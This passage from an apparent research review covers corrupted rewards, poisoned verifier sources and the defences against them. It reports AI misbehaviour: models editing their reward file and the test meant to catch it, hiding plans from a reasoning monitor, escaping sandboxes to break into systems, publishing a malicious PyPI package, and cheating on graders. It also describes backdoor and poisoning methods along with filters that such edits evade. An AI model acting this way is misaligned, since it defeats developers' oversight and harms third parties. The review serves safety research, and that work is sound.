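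After training on mathematics, the five poisoned models gave harmful responses to between 64% and 76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The same models trained without the poisoned prompts did so for between 11% and 26%. Accuracy on mathematics was at most 0.4 points lower, and safety scores without the trigger changed by less than one point. A developer who checked only ordinary performance would probably not have noticed the attack.

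This attack would work even if every source the verifier read were accurate, because the verifier checks only whether the answer to the problem is right. Inspecting the prompts might help defend against it. In source poisoning, by contrast, the prompt is harmless and the verifier wrongly accepts the answer. The experiment is still relevant to source poisoning because it shows that a reward given on a small fraction of prompts can create a strong and selective change in a language model.

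Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, attacked the simulator in which an agent trains. Developers often train robots in simulators written by other people. A simulator receives the agent's action and returns the new state of the world, and the developer's own program may calculate the reward from that state. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the simulator but can neither see nor change the reward.

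In one attack, a malicious simulator occasionally adds a trigger to what the agent sees. If the agent then takes the action the attacker chose, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, it replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. Random actions usually lead to less reward, so the agent learns that the attacker's action is best whenever it sees the trigger.

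The researchers proved that this works if acting at random is never the best strategy, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They also transferred a backdoor to a real wheeled robot. The robot normally avoided another robot at a crossing, but when the trigger was present, it accelerated and crashed.

This attack falsifies the connection between the agent's chosen action and what happens next in the simulator, but the reward still accurately scores what happened. Poisoning a verifier's source instead changes the judgment of the result and leaves that connection intact.

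A similar attack on a search agent is conceivable. The supplier of a search tool could return useful results only when the policy behaved in a certain way, and an uncompromised verifier would then reward that behaviour because it led to better answers. Rathbun and colleagues did not test language models, so this remains an inference.

### What makes an error ruinous

The most damaging flaws in these experiments rewarded behaviour that the policy could already produce, that earned more reward than doing the task honestly, and that interfered with the task. Writing "python" met all three conditions, except in the instruction-tuned model, which never wrote it. Writing "certainly" did not meet the third, because it did not interfere with the arithmetic.

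How widely each trick worked probably also explains much of the difference between the two outcomes, although the experiments used different models and tasks. Rewriting the tests earned the reward on every problem, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were specific to their problems.

A planted falsehood about the Treaty of Versailles would help the policy on very few prompts, so it would probably not cause a general collapse. It could still change what the model says about the treaty. Most of the reassuring results in these studies are about average performance on other questions, so they do not rule this out.

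The effect on the treaty question would depend on how often the false page misled the verifier. If the page makes the verifier accept 28 July and reject 28 June, it has to do so in more than half of the rollouts for J to fall below 0 and the false date to earn more reward than the true one. A page that appears only occasionally in live search results might therefore not train the model to give the false date. A page in a fixed cache could mislead the verifier every time, as long as the retriever kept selecting it.

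How the policy responds to a flawed verifier would also depend on the model being trained, and the published evidence covers few kinds of model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can behave unusually. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but a flaw that seems harmless in one Qwen model may not be harmless in another model.

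### The missing experiment

No known published study has trained a policy with a verifier that searches for evidence in sources where an attacker has planted false pages, and none of the experiments described here does so. Gupta and Joshi identified this gap in their survey, though they acknowledge that their search may have missed work that uses different terms.

Researchers have tested the parts of such an attack separately. The effects would probably combine in at least some cases, but the success rates from separate experiments can't simply be multiplied, partly because a policy in training might never give the false answer.

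A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with a clean cache and one with false pages about a few chosen facts. It would record four things:

- how often the verifier retrieved the false pages
- how often it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one
- how often the policy gave the false answer during training
- whether the trained model still gave that answer to reworded questions, with and without search

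The researchers would also need to vary how often the policy gave the false answer before training. They might overestimate the danger of arbitrary falsehoods if they used only common misconceptions, or wrongly conclude that the attack does not work if they used only answers the policy never gave.

Asking the policy about related facts would show whether the damage spread. If the policy could search too, the experiment would need a version in which only the verifier saw the false pages. Otherwise, a policy that repeated the false answer might have copied it from a page it had just read rather than learned it from the reward.

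Such an experiment would not need a frontier model. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a fixed cache, which researchers could copy and alter without touching the live web. Nobody has run the experiment yet, so the claim that a planted page can change a trained model is still inferred from experiments on the separate steps.

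## What AI developers have seen in their own training and testing

Researchers planted most of the flaws in the training experiments described so far. AI developers have also seen their models exploit flaws that nobody planted, in large training runs and in tests of finished models. Almost all of these reports are about models that cheated without outside help, and none describes an outsider changing a reward by poisoning a source.

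### An early experiment on editing a reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a laboratory test of whether a model that hacks its reward in small ways might go on to edit the reward itself. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments, each rewarding more blatant cheating than the last. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished.

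They then gave the trained model access to what looked like its own training code, including the file that calculated its reward. They had told the model it was in training and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad. They never trained it in this last environment, so any edit to the reward file had to come from what it had learned elsewhere.

The model edited the file in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those 45, it also rewrote the test meant to detect such edits. A model trained only to be helpful made no edits in 100,000 attempts. Even with a true rate of 0.003%, it would have had only a 5% chance of making none, so the difference almost certainly came from the earlier environments. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the edits substantially but did not eliminate them.

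Some readers of the published samples objected that most of the edits looked benign or confused. The user had only asked how far training had progressed, and the reward file returned −10 whatever the model did. In many samples, the model wrote that such a file could not work, tried to repair it, and told the user about the change. Another reader, who classified 25 of the edits, thought 14 had a bad motive and six were clearly bad and hidden from the user. The researchers replied that the model should not have rewritten a reward file when the user wanted only a number. But they agreed that they had cut too much discussion of motives, and added a note that some edits came from confusion.

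The motive would make little difference in training, because GRPO responds only to the reward. In a run of 100 million rollouts, about the size of Reflection AI's, a rate of 0.14% would produce about 137,000 edits if every rollout offered the same opportunity. Even a quarter of that number would be plenty for training to reinforce. In the experiment, however, the edited file did not affect any training, and developers do not normally let a policy write to the code that calculates its real reward.

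### Cheating on ordinary coding tasks

By 2025 developers were reporting that models cheated even without a special series of environments. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises work by Baker and colleagues on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A second language model read this reasoning and caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. When the researchers penalised thoughts that revealed these plans, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intentions.

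Baker and colleagues saw this during training, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, saw similar behaviour when testing finished models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that tried to get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. The models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they seem to have understood what the users wanted. The scores from these tests weren't used to train the models, but the models may have learned during training to look for scoring bugs.

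In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model they had trained in coding environments from the company's production runs. They chose environments where they knew a model could cheat, and gave the model information about the cheats beforehand. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways those environments did not reward, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code.

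This result suggests that a faulty reward can do harm well beyond the tasks it misjudges, but it may not apply when the fault comes from a poisoned web page. The spread to other misbehaviour could depend on the model recognising that it is cheating, and a policy rewarded for giving the wrong date of a treaty has no sign that anything is wrong. The researchers had also prepared the model to find the cheats, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them by itself.

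### A large training run that rewarded cheating

The most detailed account of cheating in a developer's own training came from OpenAI's investigation of a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then reviewed millions of rollouts from past training and testing, including rollouts from the training of the models behind the attack.

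In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs, but it was not supposed to see the program. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the original, and it submitted an exact copy. The grader rewarded the copy, and training reinforced the behaviour.

This is direct evidence from a frontier developer's own training that an undeserved reward can be used to update a model. However, the reference library stayed accurate, so the case resembles reading a leaked answer key more than poisoning a source. In another training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a simulated social media site, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time directly and earned the reward.

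Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In the vast majority of cases, the agent found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize.

The increase fits the theory of exploitable errors, in which a policy earns more from a loophole as it learns to use that loophole. But an agent would probably also find more loopholes as it became more skilful, even if it had never earned a reward for using one. Training a second copy of the model with the known loopholes closed would help separate the two explanations.

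Broken tasks caused much of the trouble. In May 2026 a training task referred to online files that the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for another way to get them, tried to break into the internal server that supplied software packages, and left a file there. Within days, other agents were using the server to leave notes for each other.

The same pattern appeared in the July tests. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. This group accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Results from Thaman's benchmark fit this pattern. GRPO also reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the policy cannot solve honestly.

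OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, and they did find some. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer material the agents accessed was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, and that some had also tried and failed to make the package server supply easier versions of the programs they had to attack.

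That failed attempt is the closest of these cases to a model poisoning a source that its own score depends on. A package server is a shared source that a grader might trust. The attempt happened in testing, so success would have changed the model only if OpenAI had later used the false score in training.

### A model under test that published a package

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues warned that a model might edit Wikipedia to support its own answer, though their model could only follow links and send searches. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a case in which a model did write to a public source. Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test that required it to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but the test's builders had left the connection open by mistake.

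The model read in a document that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package, and found that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number, tried to find money to pay for one, and finally used a disposable email address. It then uploaded three versions of a malicious package under that name.

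PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

The model was trying to complete the exercise when it uploaded the package, which was aimed at the fictional company. It was not trying to alter a reward or attack the program that scored the test. But the upload shows that a current model can place material in a public source that other software depends on. A verifier that automatically installed a package with that name could have run the model's code, although nobody has reported that happening.

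The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real only about 1% of the time. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because it also accepted the claim that the internet was simulated. *Gaming the Judge* found the same weakness in judges that read an agent's account of its own work.

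Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found four incidents of this severity, all in cybersecurity tests. Few of these transcripts can have offered an opportunity for such an incident, though, since the search flagged only 9.2 million for possible signs of internet access. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

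To learn whether a policy would edit a verifier's sources, a developer needs the rate of edits among rollouts in which the policy could make them. The rate across all rollouts mostly reflects how rarely the policy had the chance.

### How often finished models cheat in tests

Outside evaluators have published more figures on how often models cheat than developers have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by asking them to find hidden text in simulated computer systems, under rules about which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke those rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machines they were running on, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

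GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to a Chinese press report on the results, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026). The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance.

These are rates of attempted cheating. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand and know of no successful cheat in their published results. A language model counted the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed.

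One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities.

The newest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the tracker's launch in December 2026. The table combines figures from both.

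| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The margins of error are large. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

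The company's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file another team was still using, which harmed that team's work but didn't corrupt any measurement. Because these percentages include such cases, they probably overstate how often the models would tamper with a verifier.

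Low rates of cheating in finished models are also weak evidence about policies in training, because developers may have trained the cheating out before release. Reinforcement learning can reinforce even rare cheating. A policy that cheated in 0.8% of rollouts on a particular task would probably do so at least once in a run as long as DR Tulu's.

Reports from everyday use are the hardest to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The collection suggests that people encounter these behaviours outside laboratories, but it can't show how often, because nobody has verified the complaints or counted the sessions in which agents behaved well.

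### What developers choose to publish

Developers hold the training records, so they have the best evidence on whether corrupted rewards change large models, but they also choose which cases to describe. OpenAI's review followed a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public. The chart OpenAI published of agents probing their environment covers only part of one training run. Reports may leave out cheats that a developer quietly fixed, and they will not include those that nobody noticed.

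A developer's early account of an incident can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation after further tests and added a fourth incident that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed.

Outside investigators help, but they depend on the developer for access. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total and read more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents from training, which are the most relevant to whether false rewards changed the model.

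NIST, the US standards agency, searched past test results for agents that had solved tasks with information they should not have had. Its reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating by hand. NIST warns that its figures reflect what its detection tool found, not any model's true rate of cheating, and that the benchmarks may differ in which models and how many attempts they cover.

Most of these accounts also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what caused the cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments that varied what agents could see of their teammates' work, using 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted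 cheat, 94% cheated.

The cheating continued on a new problem where agents had no teammates' submissions to read. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, since most agents still copied it.

Vaid did not train the models, but the result makes OpenAI's message board look more important for training. GRPO compares rollouts on the assumption that each is a separate attempt. If rollouts could read each other's notes on a shared server, a cheat found by one might spread to many others before any update reinforced it.

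## Tests of defences for retrieved evidence

A developer whose verifier reads web pages can restrict which pages it reads, discard suspicious ones, limit how much any single page can affect the verdict, or train the system to search more thoroughly. Most tests of these defences used systems that answer questions or check claims for people.

### Snapshots and lists of trusted sources

Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward already relies on a snapshot, but their training run did not test it against planted pages.

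A snapshot's main weakness is that it keeps any falsehood planted before the developer made the copy. A developer could take two copies a few weeks apart and inspect the passages that differ. This would expose most short-lived vandalism, but not a falsehood that nobody had noticed.

Snapshots also go out of date. Every rollout would then be graded against the same old page, so training would push the policy towards any outdated fact on it.

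If a system retrieves evidence only from a list of trusted sites, an attacker has to get the falsehood onto one of them. A list without Reddit and similar sites would have blocked the planted comments that misled research agents in Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's simulation. But most lists would probably include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

Letting the model judge each source instead is risky. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tools of 12 agents with a program that wrote a page for each query. In one condition, every page had the style of an untrustworthy site and an address from a public list of misleading and fake websites. Several open-weight agents still answered confidently. But the pages were factually accurate, because the experiment changed only one property at a time. A strict source list would have blocked them all and left the agents with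 no evidence for the right answer.

Strict lists of approved sources exclude the most evidence for new and obscure facts, because the only page that mentions such a fact may be a local news site or a specialist's blog. If the reward requires supporting evidence, the policy would then learn to leave these facts out. If it penalizes only contradicted claims, invented facts would go unpenalized along with the true ones. New and obscure subjects are also the easiest to poison, so the developer loses the most evidence on the subjects that most need protection.

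Adding accurate pages can help too. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on standard collections and on versions with extra correct texts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time with the original collection, 11% with a moderate number of extra texts and 3% with a large number. With the original collection, the retriever usually passed the model only one correct text out of five. An attacker can get around this defence by choosing a subject with few accurate pages to add.

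### Filters that look for planted passages

The same benchmark compared seven defences. For three of the attacks, the table gives the percentage of Natural Questions queries on which the attack produced the attacker's answer. CorruptRAG plants a text that presents the right answer as outdated.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instructions | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 94 | 88 |
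| Perplexity filter | 60 | 94 | 89 |
| RobustRAG (separate answers) | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| TrustRAG (filter plus other checks) | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. This catches gibberish, but attackers now use language models to write fluent passages. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original PoisonedRAG study, a planted passage looked more suspicious than a genuine one only about a quarter of the time.

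TrustRAG did far better. It groups the retrieved passages by similarity, discards the group that looks planted, and uses the model's own knowledge to assess the rest. Zhang, Xin and colleagues still concluded from the whole benchmark that combined methods give only partial protection. TrustRAG also seems to reduce accuracy on clean evidence. One of the 13 attacks failed on Natural Questions because the retriever never picked its texts. In that test, accuracy was 99% with no defence and 82% with TrustRAG.

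Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-RAG* that defences of this kind are weak where the model knows little about the subject. That is a serious drawback for a reward model, because developers turn to search when they can't rely on the model's memory.

Newer work shows more clearly what filters miss. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) combined five warning signs, including commands to the model and contradictions between passages. Their detector caught every planted instruction, 53% of added contradictions, 20% of subtle false qualifications, and no cases in which only names or numbers had changed. Each figure rests on about 15 poisoned cases, and some of the passages the detector missed may never have reached it. The results are still discouraging, because the detector did best against planted instructions, which did the least damage to fact-checkers in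 the *GPE* tests described earlier. Edited real documents did the most damage in those tests. Such an edit can be as small as changing 28 June to 28 July on a page about the Treaty of Versailles, and the detector caught no changes of that kind.

The filter in *GuardRAG* (2026) removed at least 95% of planted passages on average and at most 10% of genuine ones. It cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack to between 0.8% and 8%, depending on the question set. But PoisonedRAG's texts are not designed to evade this filter, and *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that detecting and removing poisoned text is fragile against attackers who adapt.

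Mohanty and colleagues found that their own defence did not stop a modified attack. The defence screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has language models from three companies vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of attacks using the standard PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the exact wording of the question from the start of each planted text and added a plausible title. All 500 of the modified texts they tested passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

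The vote did not help because all three models read the same poisoned passages. Their agreement reached 96% in a setting where the attack almost always succeeded.

In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who rephrased planted texts to get past one layer of a three-layer filter. Adding a language model that checks the passages for consistency cut the attacker's success rate from 32% to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query. Running that check on every rollout would be slow, but a developer with a fixed cache could run it once per prompt, before training starts.

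### A fact-checker trained on contaminated evidence

False evidence can also damage a verifier during training. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, trained a small fact-checking model on claims paired with retrieved sentences. For each training claim, they had a language model write five false sentences that supported the wrong label. One of these sentences cited internal audits to deny a true claim about Amazon. The planted sentences made up 3.1% of one evidence collection and 7.4% of another.

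The researchers then tested the model with clean evidence, so any harm came from what it had learned. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly assigned labels, fell by up to 15% on a set of claims with three possible labels and by up to 47%, from 0.28 to 0.15, on a set with six. These figures come from single runs, and the six-label model performed poorly even without an attack. The result still suggests that poisoned documents used to train a reward model such as OpenReward's could do harm even if the model later read only accurate pages.

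The study proposes a filter called GLAD, which takes 20 retrieved sentences and keeps the ten least suspicious. A sentence looks more suspicious if it has little in common with the others. Part of the score is a sentence's average similarity to the rest:

coherence(i) = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the embedding of sentence i, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The other part measures how much the sentence's vocabulary differs from the main group's. The table compares GLAD with two older filters on the six-label claims. Each range covers two retrievers, with results averaged over five runs.

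| Filter | Planted sentences removed (%) | Lost F1 score recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 35–38 | 3–8 |
| TrustRAG | 54–55 | 47–70 |
| GLAD | 70–72 | 73–80 |

Keeping ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove about half of the planted ones, so the results in the first column are less impressive than they look. RAGDefender did worse than random selection would. GLAD had little effect on clean evidence, where it changed the F1 score by at most 0.012. Qazi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, and they suggest that such an attacker could imitate the vocabulary of genuine evidence.

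### Answering from separate groups of pages

Voting works better if each answer is based on different pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups and has a model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

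If the possible answers are known in advance, a simple majority vote is guaranteed to give the same result despite planted pages, as long as the leading answer among the genuine pages is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are planted pages.

Suppose a verifier retrieves five pages about the Treaty of Versailles, one of them planted, and takes a date from each page separately. The outcome depends on the four genuine pages:

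- **All four give 28 June 1919.** The lead is 4, and the worst the attacker can do is make the vote 4 to 1.
- **Three give 28 June and one gives 10 January 1920, when the treaty came into force.** The lead is 2, and the worst possible result is 3 to 2, so 28 June still wins.
- **Two give 28 June, one gives 10 January, and one gives no date.** The lead is only 1. The planted page can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

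If two of the five pages are planted, the guarantee holds only when all three genuine pages agree.

Longer answers are harder to count because models word them differently. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% of questions correctly with clean evidence. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker planted, even if the attacker knew the method. Most of their tests assumed one planted passage among ten.

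RobustRAG did worse in the 2025 benchmark, where the attacker's texts seem to have made up most of the five retrieved passages. No method could give a guarantee under those conditions. Xiang and colleagues explain that when planted passages outnumber useful genuine ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

*PRA-RAG* uses overlapping groups of retrieved pages. For example, five pages make ten pairs, and one planted page appears in four of them, leaving a majority of six clean pairs. Two planted pages would leave only three clean pairs, so using pairs tolerates fewer planted pages than taking an answer from each page. Tan and colleagues turn each group into an embedding, find the smallest region that contains more than half of these embeddings, and use the group at its centre. With 20% of the retrieved texts planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time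 and accuracy was 71%. They prove a limit on how far planted text can shift the chosen embedding, which is weaker than proving that the answer stays correct.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) filters whole pages instead of counting keywords, which preserves more detail. A model answers from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. In the treaty example, it would keep the four pages that give 28 June and discard the one that gives 28 July.

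This could help a reward that penalizes only contradictions. Such a reward might reject either answer when both dates are in the evidence, but it would accept the true date after the system removed the outvoted page.

With clean evidence, a judge model scored GPT-4o-mini's biographies at 81.0 out of 100 with no defence, 80.1 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG. When the last of ten pages contained a planted instruction, the score fell to 9.8 with no defence but was 79.0 with ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG needs extra computation, since for ten pages it generates ten separate answers and makes 45 comparisons before the final answer.

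Shen and colleagues prove that their method almost always excludes planted pages when there are many pages, at most a fifth are planted, and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Their proof gives no specific probability for a set as small as five pages.

Shen and colleagues treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, but Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. The planted-comment attack supports their caution, since a comment planted on an established page benefits from that page's rank. ReliabilityRAG is also weaker when the top-ranked page is malicious. In a version that samples from 50 pages and favours the highest-ranked, a planted instruction on the first page reduced one model's accuracy on recent news from 72% to 54%, while one on the last page had no effect.

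### Counting copies once

All of these votes can fail if several pages copied the same mistake. Suppose three of five pages took a false date, 28 July, from one vandalised encyclopedia entry, while the other two took the true date, 28 June, from separate archives. Counting pages favours the false date by 3 to 2, but counting original sources favours the true one by 2 to 1.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) traces each piece of evidence back to its original sources and treats two pieces as independent only if both have known sources and share none. Paraphrases of one document therefore count once, however many sites publish them.

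It is hard to tell which sources copied from which, because web pages often don't say where they got a fact. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that people who want to look independent can also hide or falsify that information. Models may also give too much weight to claims about where a text came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a text's claimed origin changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing confirmed the claim. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that could exploit this, in which one planted document cites several supposedly independent authorities. The paper does not test the attack against any defences.

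### Training agents to look past repeated claims

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested whether search agents treat copies of a claim as separate evidence. The agents answered questions that required several facts, using a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia that still included the passage containing the answer. Adding eight paraphrases of a false claim overturned 58% to 73% of the answers the agents had previously got right.

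Ordinary reinforcement learning made this worse. An agent rewarded only for matching a stored answer can stop at the first passage that states an answer, and it faces no penalty for guessing. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The first three columns cover tests with eight false copies, and the first column counts only questions that the agent answered correctly without them. The last column covers tests in which the researchers deleted the evidence for the true answer.

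| Defence or training | Switched to the false answer | Found the original passage | Answered correctly | Declined when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 63.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 46.7 |
| Merging pages with a shared template | 59.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 46.8 |
| TrustRAG | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
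| EchoSpec | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8 | 29.4 | 19.0 | 36.5 |

The two defences that looked for copies did not help, because the paraphrases shared neither wording nor a template. TrustRAG did much better with eight copies than with one or three, probably because a large group of similar passages is easier to spot.

The copies worked mainly by crowding out the original passage. Agents that found the original switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for those that did not. Some of that gap may be because the original is easier to find on easier questions. But a filter that removes retrieved passages cannot supply one the agent never found.

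EchoSpec therefore trains the agent to keep searching. The agent first learns from examples in which a larger model searches past the copies until it finds the original. It then trains by reinforcement learning on versions of Wikipedia with true copies, false copies, altered evidence or missing evidence. The agent earns 1 for a right answer after finding the original passage or for declining when the evidence is missing, 0.25 for a right answer without finding that passage, 0 for declining an answerable question, and −0.1 for a wrong answer. It also earns a bonus for finding relevant passages.

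Once the agent has found the original passage, answering is worthwhile if its chance p of being right satisfies p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 9%. Standard GRPO would remove this threshold because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four of eight rollouts answer wrongly and the other four decline, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. When Yang and colleagues kept the division, agents declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, so EchoSpec omits it.

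EchoSpec halved the rate of switching to the false answer, and the trained agent also did well with two search systems that were new to it. But with eight false copies, the agent answered only about 17% of questions correctly. It declined to answer 38% of questions when the evidence was missing and 28% when the evidence was present, so it was not good at distinguishing the two cases.

This training protects the agent that searches rather than the reward, which came from known answers that no planted page could change. A developer could train a search-based verifier the same way, but would need many questions with known answers and identified original sources.

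### Putting these defences inside a reward

None of these tests involved training a policy on a reward that included a filter, a vote or a rule for counting copies. Such a test might give different results, partly because training repeats the same questions. With a fixed cache, a filter could fail on the same prompts every time, which would do more harm than the same number of failures scattered at random.

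Declining to give a verdict also does less harm in training than in a chatbot. MADAM-RAG, a defence in which several models debate the retrieved passages, declined 76% of questions with clean evidence when Yang and colleagues tested it. Few chatbot users would accept that, but a developer with plenty of prompts might if the remaining verdicts were reliable. They were not reliable enough here, because with eight false copies among the passages, MADAM-RAG still switched to the false answer on 48% of the questions it had previously got right. An attacker could also stop a cautious verifier from judging a subject by planting contradictions about it.

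## Tests of defences for grading code and for the training loop

Developers can keep a policy from rewriting its own score by putting the grader where the policy cannot access it, or by changing how training uses the scores. Checking web evidence more carefully does not prevent this rewriting.

### Keeping the policy away from the grader

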